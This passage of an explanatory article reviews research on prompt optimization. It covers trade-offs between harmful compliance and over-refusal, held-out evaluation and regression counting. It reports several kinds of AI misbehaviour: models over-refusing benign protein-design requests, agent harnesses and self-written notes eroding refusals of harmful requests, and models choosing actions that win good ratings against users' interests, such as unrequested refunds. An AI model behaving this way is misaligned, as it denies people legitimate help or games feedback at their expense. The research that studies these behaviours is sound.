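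Dherin and colleagues ran the search with 16 values of $\rho$ between 0 and 5,000. At values up to 5, harmful compliance fell below 2%, but over-refusal rose above 50%. At values of 1,000 or more, both rates stayed close to those of the original instruction. Some of the suffixes found at values in between lowered both rates.

In the version most like ordinary prompt optimization, the program kept the safety sentence, added a human-written suffix, and replaced the suffix's words one at a time, favoring readable text. It found 65 candidates that beat the original instruction on both rates on the validation requests, and 31 of them still did on the held-out test requests.

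"Improved both" includes very small improvements. The candidate that Dherin and colleagues name as the overall winner cut harmful compliance by 2.96 points, which is statistically significant. Its over-refusal fell by 0.82 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.58 to a rise of 7.94. The safest reading is that the candidate reduced harmful answers without detectably increasing over-refusal. The search also fixed a fault in its starting suffix, which had cut harmful compliance by 3.75 points but raised over-refusal by 5.96.

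Without the readability condition, the search found fewer candidates, but 10 of 11 held up on the test requests. The strongest significantly lowered both rates, by 2.81 and 3.59 points. Because it is the best of its group, its results probably somewhat overstate the method's effect.

This optimizer's objective included both harmful and harmless requests, so the experiment can't show what happens to safety when an optimizer pursues accuracy alone. The method also needs access to the model's internal vectors, which a company that uses a model through an API doesn't have. Such a company can still copy the basic design by scoring every candidate prompt on both kinds of request.

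### More refusals, worse discrimination

If a company tracks only how often its assistant refuses, it can mistake a decline for an improvement. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared the refusals of 19 models in May 2026. The benchmark has 141 requests for help with protein design, in groups of three that pose the same kind of task with different proteins. In each group, the benign request concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline request a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use request a toxin or a protein from the most tightly regulated organisms. Weidener and colleagues calculate J from the benign and dual-use requests.

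| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | All requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused many more requests than version 4.5, but the extra refusals added little safety because version 4.5 already refused every dual-use request. Of the 23 requests that only the newer version consistently refused, 21 were benign and 2 borderline. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of all 19 models but almost no ability to tell the tiers apart. Grok 4.20 had the highest J despite refusing fewer than half of the requests.

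RefusalBench compares models and their versions, not prompts. It gave every model the same short system prompt, asking it to act as a computational biology research assistant and answer as completely as possible. But the same arithmetic applies to prompts. If the support company had replaced one system prompt with another and got the same two rows of results as Opus, a test with only harmful requests would have shown no change.

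J also depends on which requests the evaluator decides a model should refuse. The dual-use requests describe legitimate research, so a model that answers them isn't necessarily wrong. Weidener and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison that replaced them with 15 plainly harmful requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922. The support company would likewise have to decide whether, say, a question about exporting another employee's messages belongs in its harmful set.

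In a small side test, Weidener and colleagues tried four other wordings of the system prompt with five models on 36 of the requests. Overall refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro. Those three had refused fewer than 1% of requests in the main experiment, so at least one wording must have made each of them refuse many requests.

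The difference probably arises because some refusals don't come from the model's reading of its prompt. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals gave the same type of reason, which suggests a fixed policy and possibly a filter outside the model. A developer can't change such a filter through the system prompt. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on benign requests varied with wording, from 41.7% to 61.7%.

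### Task instructions and tools around a model

A product's system prompt usually contains far more about the task than about safety, and the product often gives the model tools too. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested how this kind of setup affects refusals. Without changing the models' weights, they placed each of four GPT models in five "harnesses", the software that turns a model into a research agent by adding instructions, scientific tools and a procedure for working in steps. Each agent then received 50 undisguised harmful chemistry requests, three times each.

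The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 alone and in four of the harnesses. A request counts as answered if a panel of model judges rated at least one of the three replies harmful. The last column is accuracy on 50 difficult science questions.

| GPT-5.2 | Harmful requests answered | Average refusal rate | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 2% | 98.7% | 62% |
| STELLA | 2% | 95.3% | 76% |
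| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 84.0% | 68% |
| Biomni | 24% | 78.0% | 70% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 18.7% | 28% |

Harnesses that answered more science questions correctly did not always answer more harmful requests. STELLA had the largest gain in accuracy and no increase in harmful answers, while DrugAgent did much worse on both accuracy and safety.

Refusals could also rise. Without a harness, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 57.3% in Biomni, 58.0% in CACTUS and 64.7% in ChemToolAgent. In DrugAgent it refused only 8.7%, yet on average 1.3% of its replies there were harmful, compared with 2.7% without a harness. A reply can fail to help with a harmful request because it is incomplete or technically wrong, so harm doesn't always rise when refusals fall. Lee, Sriram and Erichson warn against relying on such errors for protection, since better models will make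 fewer of them.

A harness contains many things besides a prompt, and this experiment can't identify which of them affected refusals. It also didn't measure over-refusal, so the rise in GPT-6-Luna's refusals could reflect a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just more caution in general. Developers can still conclude that a model's published safety results may not hold for a product built on that model, even if nobody changed the safety instructions.

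### Ordinary optimization followed by a safety test

Very few experiments have optimized a prompt for an ordinary task and then measured both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Two older studies come closest, and each leaves out part of the comparison.

*Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares four optimizers that improve only task performance with its own optimizer, which also improves a safety score. The score comes from a judge model's ratings of replies to 150 harmful questions. On a sentiment-classification task, prompts from three of the four task-only optimizers scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for safety, so optimizing for the task alone could still produce a safe prompt. On a spelling task, prompts from all four scored between 0.30 and 0.63.

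On the spelling task, Sinha and colleagues' own optimizer could favor either accuracy or safety, depending on how the two were weighted. One prompt had a task score of 0.710 and a safety score of 0.440, and another, found with the opposite weighting, had 0.610 and 0.933. The optimizer also found a compromise with 0.690 and 0.800, which keeps nearly all of the accuracy and most of the safety. With only 50 test questions per task, small differences in accuracy mean little. The researchers compare optimized prompts with one another and not with the prompt they started from, so the low safety scores don't show that optimization made the prompts less safe. They also didn't measure over-refusal, and the models they used, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, are long out of date.

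The second study compares a model before and after a change, but the change was adding notes to its context instead of rewriting its prompt. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that improve themselves through experience. One, a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary software-repair tasks and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then put those strategies in the model's context and asked it for harmful code.

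Before the agent had any notes, it refused 99.4% of the harmful requests and carried out 0.6%. With the notes, it refused 54.4%, carried out 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%. Like an optimized prompt, the notes were text a model wrote to do better at a task, and nobody intended them to affect safety.

The experiment doesn't show why the notes had this effect. They may have contained advice that discourages refusing, such as to always produce working code, or any long text about programming might have had a similar effect. Comparing them with unrelated notes of the same length would help separate the two explanations. An optimizer that adds pages of task advice to a system prompt could plausibly have the same effect, but results from one agent don't establish that it would.

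### What a helpfulness score rewards

Over-refusal measures whether the assistant answers harmless requests, but not how good the answers are. A model judge can rate their quality, but only from the text, without evidence of whether the advice worked for the customer. Length, a confident tone and agreement with the customer are easy to detect, so they can raise the rating even when the advice is poor.

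Length is the simplest case. Suppose a candidate prompt makes replies longer but no more useful. In 60% of comparisons, the judge sees a real difference in quality, and the old and new prompts win equally often. In the other 40%, the replies are equally good, and the judge picks the longer one 70% of the time. The new prompt then wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Over 200 comparisons, this would pass an ordinary test of statistical significance. Replies can also get longer when the metric doesn't favor length, as they did in Han and Kim's experiment, where the score was exact match.

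A preference for confident answers discourages abstention. "You have 45 days" reads better than "The documents don't say", even when the documents don't contain the answer. A preference for agreement matters most when the customer is mistaken. If a customer wrongly writes that their plan surely includes free returns, a reply that confirms it will seem more pleasant than one that corrects them, and a judge without the help documents can't tell which reply is correct.

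Customers' own ratings have the same weakness. Shao and colleagues gave leading models 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions, the feedback each action had received, and a new request. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best feedback, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a service agent offered refunds that customers hadn't requested, because refunds had earned good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand to test for this behavior, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it would occur in normal use.

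Helpfulness scores can also measure different things. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) optimized a system prompt for helpfulness on harmful requests. The peak rate of harmful compliance fell by 2 points with one published score but rose by 16 to 18 points with two others that reflect harmlessness less. A company that adopts a ready-made helpfulness score should check whether it gives credit for a proper refusal.

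Splitting helpfulness into several criteria makes the score easier to inspect, but averaging them can still hide a loss in one. Barmina and colleagues had a judge rate replies to sensitive messages on four criteria: whether the model refused, whether it used a recognized psychological technique, whether it referred the person to outside help, and whether the reply was relevant. Their fine-tuned model raised the average from 71.9 to 82.7 out of 100. Referrals rose from 64.8% to 99.8% of replies, but relevance fell from 3.90 to 3.37 on a five-point scale. The researchers read the least relevant replies and found a standard crisis message that often didn't fit. In some replies the model treated factual questions as emergencies, and in others it mistook victims for perpetrators.

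A developer can test a judge for these preferences before using it to optimize prompts. To test for a preference for length, the developer can pad good replies with sentences that add nothing and see whether their scores rise. To test for a preference for confidence, they can remove justified warnings from replies. To test for a preference for agreement, they can change what the customer claims to believe while keeping the correct answer the same. In both cases, they can then see whether the scores change.

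General agreement with people is a weaker check. Barmina and colleagues chose their judge because it agreed best with two human raters on 50 replies, scoring 0.57 and 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used it only to compare systems with one another. But if most of the judge's errors favor longer replies, even a comparison will give an advantage to the prompt that produces them, whether or not they are better.

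## How held-out data exposes overfitting

Even with a fair scorer, a prompt usually does better on the examples used to find it than on new ones. One reason is that the prompt includes details copied from those examples, as the MLflow prompt may have done with its rule about sentences that begin "will provide information". The other is that an optimizer compares many candidates whose scores depend partly on chance, so the top scorer tends to have been lucky. A developer can remove copied details by editing the prompt, but needs more validation examples to reduce the effect of luck.

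### How lucky the winner is

Suppose an optimizer writes 20 prompts for the support assistant, and all of them are equally good. With any of them, the assistant would answer 80% of customers' questions correctly in the long run. The optimizer tests each prompt on its own random sample of 100 questions. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance deviation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

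or 4 points. The highest of 20 such scores lies 1.87 standard errors above the average, so the winner appears about 7.5 points better than it is. If the company then tests the winner on 100 new questions, its expected score falls from 87.5% back to 80%, although the prompt contains no copied answers. A drop between validation and test scores is therefore weak evidence of memorization. With 400 questions per prompt, the expected drop would be half as large.

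Most optimizers score all candidates on the same validation questions. Two equally good prompts then tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which leaves less room for one to get ahead by luck. If $r$ is the correlation between two prompts' results across questions, the expected inflation of the winner's score relative to the others is about $1.87\times 4\times\sqrt{1-r}$ points:

| Correlation between prompts | Questions out of 100 on which two prompts differ | Winner's apparent advantage |
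|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 7.5 points |
| 0.5 | 16 | 5.3 points |
| 0.8 | 6 | 3.3 points |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1.7 points |

The rest of the chance variation affects all the prompts together. If the validation questions happen to be easy, every score goes up, including the seed prompt's. The choice of winner and its measured gain over the seed stay the same, but the company will overestimate the accuracy it will get on its live website.

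A shared set also lets lucky results persist. Scoring the winning prompt again on the same questions mostly repeats them, and prompts rewritten from it may inherit them. Measuring how much of the score was luck requires new questions.

### Large gaps from selection alone

*Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2025) studied how to select prompts without rewriting them. For each of ten tasks, five instructions were combined with 50 sets of worked examples to make 250 prompts. This pool was fixed before the search began, so no prompt could adapt to the validation questions. The paper's method, HbBoPs, tries prompts on a few questions first, then tests the promising ones on more.

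On a scale where 0 is the best prompt in the pool and 1 is the worst, the prompts HbBoPs chose had an average error of 0.029 on validation data and 0.150 on test data across the tasks and three models. Raising the search budget from a quarter to the full amount cut validation error by 64% (from 0.081 to 0.029) but test error by only 21% (from 0.190 to 0.150). The longer search did find better prompts, but the improvement was smaller than the validation scores suggested. Part of the gap between validation and test error comes from the scale itself. The best prompt on a finite test set is partly lucky, so even the truly best prompt would usually score above 0.

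Luck can also distort a comparison between search methods. With Claude 3 Haiku and a quarter of the budget, HbBoPs reduced error relative to a rival method by a median of 12.1% on validation data and 6.6% on test data. With the full budget, the advantage shrank to 1.8% on validation data, and HbBoPs was slightly behind on test data.

Ji tried to optimize a panel of groundedness judges using only 24 development items. One search began by rewriting the prompt of the panel's "skeptic", and another began with its "domain expert". Both resulting panels judged 16 development items correctly, one more than the original panel. On 120 held-out items, the first panel got 71 right, the second got 61, and the original got 64, so the second search had probably found nothing useful and may have done harm. With 24 items and accuracy near 67%, the standard error is almost 10 percentage points, so a gain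 of one item is weak evidence of improvement.

The held-out comparison involved selection too, because Ji tested seven alternatives on those 120 items. The best one's gain had a p-value of 0.0156, meaning that a rewrite with no real effect would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time. With seven such rewrites, the chance of at least one difference that large is up to seven times as high, or about 11%. The 5-point gain in Ji's replication is more convincing because its 120 items were not used to choose the panel, though repeated runs of the original panel differed by about 3.3 points.

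The early OPRO experiments in 2023 had no separate validation set by default. Yang and colleagues chose prompts by their accuracy on training questions, which was often 5 to 20 points higher than on test questions. Several of the best prompts for school mathematics were single sentences, too short to contain copied answers, so luck probably explains much of the gap. If every candidate's score is inflated by the same amount, the ranking stays correct and the search still finds a good prompt. Yang and colleagues concluded that a small training set was enough to reach high test accuracy, but the training score was a poor predictor of how well the chosen prompt would do.

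### A prompt that copied its training answers

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) examines a prompt that had plainly memorized its examples. The researchers used GEPA to optimize an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. The agent has two system prompts, one for planning and writing the report and one for research. Its reward is zero if the answer is wrong, and otherwise a weighted average of four checks: whether the cited links exist, whether the sources are relevant, whether they support the claims, and whether the citations are numbered properly.

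The researchers divided the questions by topic. They had 24 training questions, 24 validation questions and 500 test questions, and no topic appeared in more than one set. On the validation questions, the average reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test questions, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079, with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107. Two further runs of the optimizer gave similar results:

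| Run | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

All three runs produced a real improvement, but a smaller one than their validation scores indicated. The validation gains also didn't reliably show which run had worked best, since run 1 beat run 3 on validation data but not on test data.

The winning prompts from run 1 included sections headed "Known Benchmark Facts" and "Known Prior Research Hints", which listed training questions with their answers and source links. These sections made up 52% of the planning prompt and 39% of the research prompt. Lumer and colleagues nevertheless found evidence against memorization as the cause of the gap between validation and test gains. When they ran the agent on the 24 training questions, the new prompts raised the reward by only 0.090, close to the gain on unseen topics. The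 agent answered 92% of those questions correctly with either version of the prompts, so it mostly did not need the copied answers.

The division by topic supports the same conclusion, because the validation questions shared no topics with the training questions, so answers copied from one set could hardly have raised the score on the other. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to choosing the best of several candidates from a noisy judge's scores on 24 questions.

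The amount of noise makes this plausible. In the published test results, the gain on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.32, which gives a standard error of 0.065 for the mean gain over 24 questions. Choosing the best of run 1's six rewrites could therefore inflate the gain by up to about 0.08 on average, compared with an actual gap of 0.123. The seed prompts also happened to score 0.030 lower on the validation questions than on the test questions, which accounts for about a quarter of the gap. In a smaller experiment, the judge scored each answer three times to reduce noise, but the gap didn't shrink. It was 0.049 with triple scoring and 0.043 without. This is weak evidence because there were only two runs of each version, but it suggests that the choice of questions matters more than the judge's inconsistency.

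In one version of the same experiment, GEPA received only an overall score, without comments on the individual citation checks. The average validation reward rose by 0.040, but the reward on 120 held-out questions fell by 0.021. A developer who looked only at the validation result would have adopted prompts that were probably no better than the old ones and possibly worse.

Lumer and colleagues also removed the copied answers and kept the general rules, such as giving one claim per citation and checking that the cited page supports it. On 100 held-out questions, the average reward was 0.684 with the seed prompts, 0.731 with the rules alone and 0.767 with the full prompts. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, because its 95% interval (−0.021 to 0.096) includes zero. The copied answers may therefore be useless, as the researchers believe, but this test is too small to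 rule out a modest benefit.

Copied answers could matter more for the support assistant, whose customers ask repeatedly about the same few policies. Lumer and colleagues expect more memorization in narrow fields like this. If the optimizer wrote "the return period is 45 days" into the prompt, the assistant would get many validation and test questions right without relying on the fetched documents. The scores would stay high until the company changed its policy, but reading the prompt would reveal the problem sooner.

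### A clinical study with almost no gap

Optimizing a prompt does not always leave a gap between its scores on tuning data and held-out data. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had a model extract information from hospital discharge summaries using three differently worded prompts. The model answered "yes", "no" or "not documented" for each of 17 items, such as whether a patient had been in shock. Murin measured agreement between the prompts' answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

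One prompt often disagreed with the other two, so an automated procedure rewrote it using 150 notes, which reduced the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75. Murin then ran all three prompts once on 150 held-out notes. The median kappa was 0.70 on both sets and between 0.65 and 0.67 on three larger samples.

The procedure stopped after two rounds. It accepted a rewrite if the output kept the required fields and values, and it didn't search a large pool for the highest score. With so little selection, chance had little opportunity to inflate the results. The result is also less reassuring than it looks, because kappa here measures agreement between prompts, not accuracy, and all three prompts could make the same mistake. The figure is also a median over many items and pairs of prompts, so a rewrite that overfitted on a few items might barely change it.

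### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set loses its value if developers keep using it to make decisions. Suppose the support company runs an optimizer, checks the result on its test set, changes a setting and tries again. After 20 attempts, it keeps the prompt with the highest test score. The company has then used the test set as a validation set, and the winning prompt's score is inflated in the same way, even if nobody has read the test questions.

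Examples can also leak between the training and test sets. Customers often ask the same question in different words, so a random split may put one version in each set. A prompt that includes the answer to the training version will then do well on the test version. To prevent this, the company can group questions by help document and keep each group in one set, as Lumer and colleagues did with news topics. They also wrote 96 new questions about their training topics and found a gain of 0.112, compared with 0.079 on unseen topics. Because the gain was smaller on the topics whose answers the prompts contained, they think the agent's improvements in citation carried over especially well to training topics.

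Finally, old test questions become a poor sample of new ones when the inputs change, such as when the company launches a product or customers start writing longer messages. Lumer and colleagues suggest regularly measuring the gain on fresh questions about subjects the optimizer hasn't seen, and checking the prompt for copied facts at the same time.

### Reusing a held-out set more safely

Fresh questions with approved answers are expensive, so researchers have designed ways to get more use out of an old set by limiting what developers learn from it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a method for machine-learning competitions, in which contestants submit many models for testing on the same hidden data. A company could apply it to prompts as follows:

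1. A program scores the new prompt on the held-out set and keeps the result hidden.
2. If the score beats the best announced score by more than a fixed step, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and announces it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, the program announces the old best score again.

With a step of 2 points, a series of prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden score | Announced best |
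|---|---|---|
| Seed | 80.3% | 80% |
| A | 81.7% | 80% |
| B | 82.6% | 82% |
| C | 79.1% | 82% |
| D | 84.9% | 84% |

The developer never learns that A did slightly better than the seed, so small lucky differences cannot steer the next rewrite.

Blum and Hardt prove that the announced score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far, even if each submission depends on earlier announcements. For $k$ submissions and $n$ held-out examples, the error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

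$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Without the constant, the bound is 0.42 for 20 prompts and 100 examples, and 0.11 for 20 prompts and 10,000 examples. It therefore guarantees almost nothing for the small example sets common in prompt optimization, though the procedure may do better in practice.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that compares each candidate prompt's average score on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the developer receives only the training score. If they differ by more, the developer receives the held-out score, also with noise added. The program stops answering after it has given out a fixed number of held-out scores. The developer therefore learns something new from the held-out set mainly when a prompt has overfitted.

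Either method could sit between the developer and the test set while the optimizer continues to use exact scores on its own validation set.

### What generalization bounds guarantee

A generalization bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a prompt can do on new examples than on the examples used to choose it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, start from a standard bound of a type known as PAC-Bayes. For a single chosen prompt $p$, its simplest form is

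$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. $P(p)$ is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's exact wording before seeing the training examples. Short, natural prompts have a higher probability and so a smaller penalty. The reasoning is that very few prompts are that probable, so it would be surprising if one of them fitted the training examples by luck.

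Madras and colleagues optimized prompts for detecting hate speech, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran one search for the lowest training error and another for the lowest value of a related bound. The bounds should hold with 90% probability, and the last column shows them recalculated as if the researchers had scored every prompt on 160 examples.

| Prompt | Training error | Test error | Bound | Bound for 160 examples |
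|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written question | 17.5% | 14.5% | 149.7% | 64.4% |
| Optimized for accuracy | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% | 95.3% |
| Optimized for the bound | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% | 46.8% |

The prompt with the lowest training error was a 30-word question that listed race, religion and other characteristics, but its error rose by 5.4 points on the test set. The prompt with the lowest upper bound on error, "Is this hate speech?", had a lower test error than the longer prompt. A bound above 100% is "vacuous" because no error rate can be higher than that. Even the best bound guarantees only that the error is below 46.8%, while the measured test error was 11.2%.

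Held-out data gives a much tighter bound on the true error. With 160 examples and $\delta=0.1$, the penalty in the formula above is about 28 points for the shortest prompt and 53 points for the long one. If the company instead tests one finished prompt on 160 new examples, then by a standard bound, the true error is at most 8.5 points above the measured error, with the same 90% probability. For the best of 20 prompts written before anyone looked at those examples, the margin is 12.9 points. Prompt length doesn't affect either margin.

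The difference is larger for long system prompts. A prompt of a few hundred words could plausibly have a probability whose natural logarithm is −1,000, in which case the company would need about 50,000 training examples to reduce the penalty to 10 points. Bounds like these help explain why short prompts can generalize from little data, but they are of little use for certifying a typical optimized system prompt.

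Both kinds of guarantee assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, neither applies.

### When the questions change

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, studied prompts that hold up on similar data and fail on data that has shifted. They define "prompt distributional overfitting" as a fall in training error together with a growing gap between that error and the error on a different distribution of examples. They blame prompts that become longer and fill up with narrow rules. In a counting task, "list each item before counting" is useful for every question, whereas "count tomatoes as vegetables" is useful for very few. Their measure of the problem is

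$$I(p)=|p|\,(1-\bar{s}),$$

where $|p|$ is the prompt's length in tokens and $\bar{s}$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A 100-token prompt with an average of 0.9 has a value of 10. A 400-token prompt with an average of 0.5 has a value of 200.

Nobody can measure $\bar{s}$ directly, so Fu and colleagues' optimizer, TextReg, relies on a language model's judgment. The model sorts each suggested correction into general rules, patches for single cases and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. After each rewrite, the optimizer checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% or become narrower. If it has, the optimizer next requests a shorter or more general version, while still giving priority to fixing errors on the task.

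The researchers optimized prompts on two kinds of logic puzzles with three objects. In one, the model works out the order of the objects, and in the other, it tracks them through a series of swaps. The researchers then tested the prompts on new puzzles with three objects and on harder ones with seven.

| | Seed | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects, ordering | 91.0% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
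| Three objects, swapping | 84.5% | 89.8% | 86.0% |
| Seven objects, both kinds | 42.0% | 39.8% | 47.0% |
| Prompt length (tokens) | 41 | 351 | 160 |

TextGrad's prompts had the highest accuracy on both kinds of three-object puzzle, so they would probably have scored highest on a held-out set drawn from the same source. On seven-object puzzles, they did slightly worse than the seed prompt, and TextReg's did better. The company can therefore choose the wrong prompt by using an ordinary held-out set if its future questions will be harder than its past ones.

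The comparison is weakened by a change of model. The three-object results come from the model used during optimization, but the seven-object results are averages over two other models. TextGrad's prompts may have lost accuracy partly because they suited the first model, as well as because the puzzles were harder. In some tests, Fu and colleagues used the same model throughout and TextReg still beat TextGrad, but those tests didn't compare either optimizer with the seed.

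Across four models and six shifted datasets, TextGrad's prompts did worse than a simple request to reason step by step in 14 of 24 comparisons, but better in 7 and equally well in 3. Prompt length doesn't fully explain the failures. Adding a length penalty to TextGrad raised its average accuracy on seven-object swapping puzzles only from 57.7% to 58.6%, while TextReg reached 64.1%. All these results come from TextReg's developers.

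The support company could test for this problem by setting aside all questions about one product, or the longest messages, in addition to a random sample. Such a set covers only the changes the company thought of, but it can still reveal rules that work only for a narrow group of questions.

### New questions, same metric

A held-out set corrects for luck and memorization in whatever the company measures. Han and Kim's optimized prompts did improve accuracy on held-out questions, but they also led the model to write text before the JSON object, which exact match did not detect. Ten times as many test questions would have made the accuracy figure more precise without revealing the format problem.

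The research agent's reward did not account for token use, so its scores on the 500 test questions could not show whether the optimized agent used more tokens. Lumer and colleagues measured token use separately on six held-out questions and found that the optimized agent used about 32% more tokens per question, mostly because it read more source material. The extra reading may well have been worthwhile.

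## Comparing two prompts item by item

Two rewritten prompts can both raise the support assistant's score from 160 to 162 correct answers out of 200 but affect customers very differently. One corrects two wrong answers and changes nothing else, while the other corrects ten but breaks eight that used to be right. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) uses these counts to show what an average leaves out. Under the second prompt, a customer who repeats one of those eight questions will get a wrong answer instead of the right one they got before.

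### Repairs, new violations, net change and churn

Let $c_i(p)$ be 1 if the reply to question $i$ under prompt $p$ meets a requirement, and 0 if it doesn't. For an old prompt $p$ and a new prompt $q$, the basic counts are

$$R=\#\{i: c_i(p)=0,\ c_i(q)=1\},\qquad G=\#\{i: c_i(p)=1,\ c_i(q)=0\}.$$

$R$ is the number of repairs and $G$ the number of new violations. Mitra and Mahmud call them recoveries and regressions. Two more numbers follow from them:

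$$N=R-G,\qquad C=R+G.$$

$N$ is the net change, and dividing it by the number of questions gives the change in accuracy. Han and Kim's net regression is the same figure with the opposite sign. $C$ is the churn, the number of questions whose result changed in either direction. Both prompts in the example have a net change of 2, but the first has a churn of 2 and the second a churn of 18.

A developer can calculate these numbers separately for every requirement that a program or judge can mark as met or not met. In this invented example, the support company compares two prompts on 200 questions:

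| Requirement | Repairs | New violations | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 24 | 10 | +14 | 34 |
| Valid JSON | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Cited document supports the answer | 12 | 13 | −1 | 25 |
| Refuses only when it should | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

The citation average falls by only half a point, although 13 replies that were supported no longer are. Adding up the rows would give a net change of +7 and hide the four new errors in refusals.

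### Negative flips in model updates

Quinn McNemar published a statistical test based on counts like $R$ and $G$ in 1947. Machine-learning researchers have since used such counts to study what happens when a new model replaces an old one. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) imagine an update to photo software that makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels some pictures the old version got right. They call each of these new errors a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is $G$ divided by the number of items.

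Negative flips occur even between models of equal quality. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of images, but their results differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the results from right to wrong without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker classifier, with ResNet-152 turned about 3% from right to wrong.

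With a smaller classifier, Yan and colleagues trained the new model to stay close to the old one, especially on images the old one had labelled correctly. This reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. At least for image models, then, it is possible to reduce negative flips without losing much accuracy.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, applied the idea to language models accessed through an API. They kept four prompts for detecting toxic comments fixed and compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Across the updates, 10.9% of the predictions went from right to wrong. When an update raised a prompt's accuracy, it still made at least one correct prediction wrong 87.9% of the time.

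With so many changes, Ma and colleagues think it impractical to treat every question as a test that must keep passing, so they recommend tracking groups of similar questions. In one of their datasets, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the data. The support company could likewise count new violations by topic, because eight broken answers about refunds suggest a specific fault in the prompt, while eight spread across topics may not.

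### How much changes behind a small gain

Mitra and Mahmud counted these changes for prompts that their optimizer, RFDPO, had rewritten. In RFDPO, GPT-5 revises the prompt for up to three rounds. From the second round on, its input includes every training and validation question that its previous edit fixed or broke. Each new round starts from the latest revision, even if accuracy has dropped.

They used five benchmarks and two smaller task models. The tasks were deciding whether courtroom evidence is hearsay, answering exam questions in six subjects from MMLU, following instructions that a program can check (IFBench), solving competition mathematics problems (AIME), and removing personal details from requests before an outside model sees them (PUPA). The table shows the results on test questions:

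| Benchmark and task model | Questions | Accuracy before, after | Repairs | New violations | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 53.3%, 50.0% | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 55.3%, 65.8% | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 44.7%, 71.1% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 40.5%, 45.2% | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 42.9%, 66.7% | 12 | 2 | 14 |
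| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 71.4%, 69.4% | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 71.4%, 73.5% | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 75.1%, 77.2% | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 81.0%, 83.3% | 17 | 8 | 25 |

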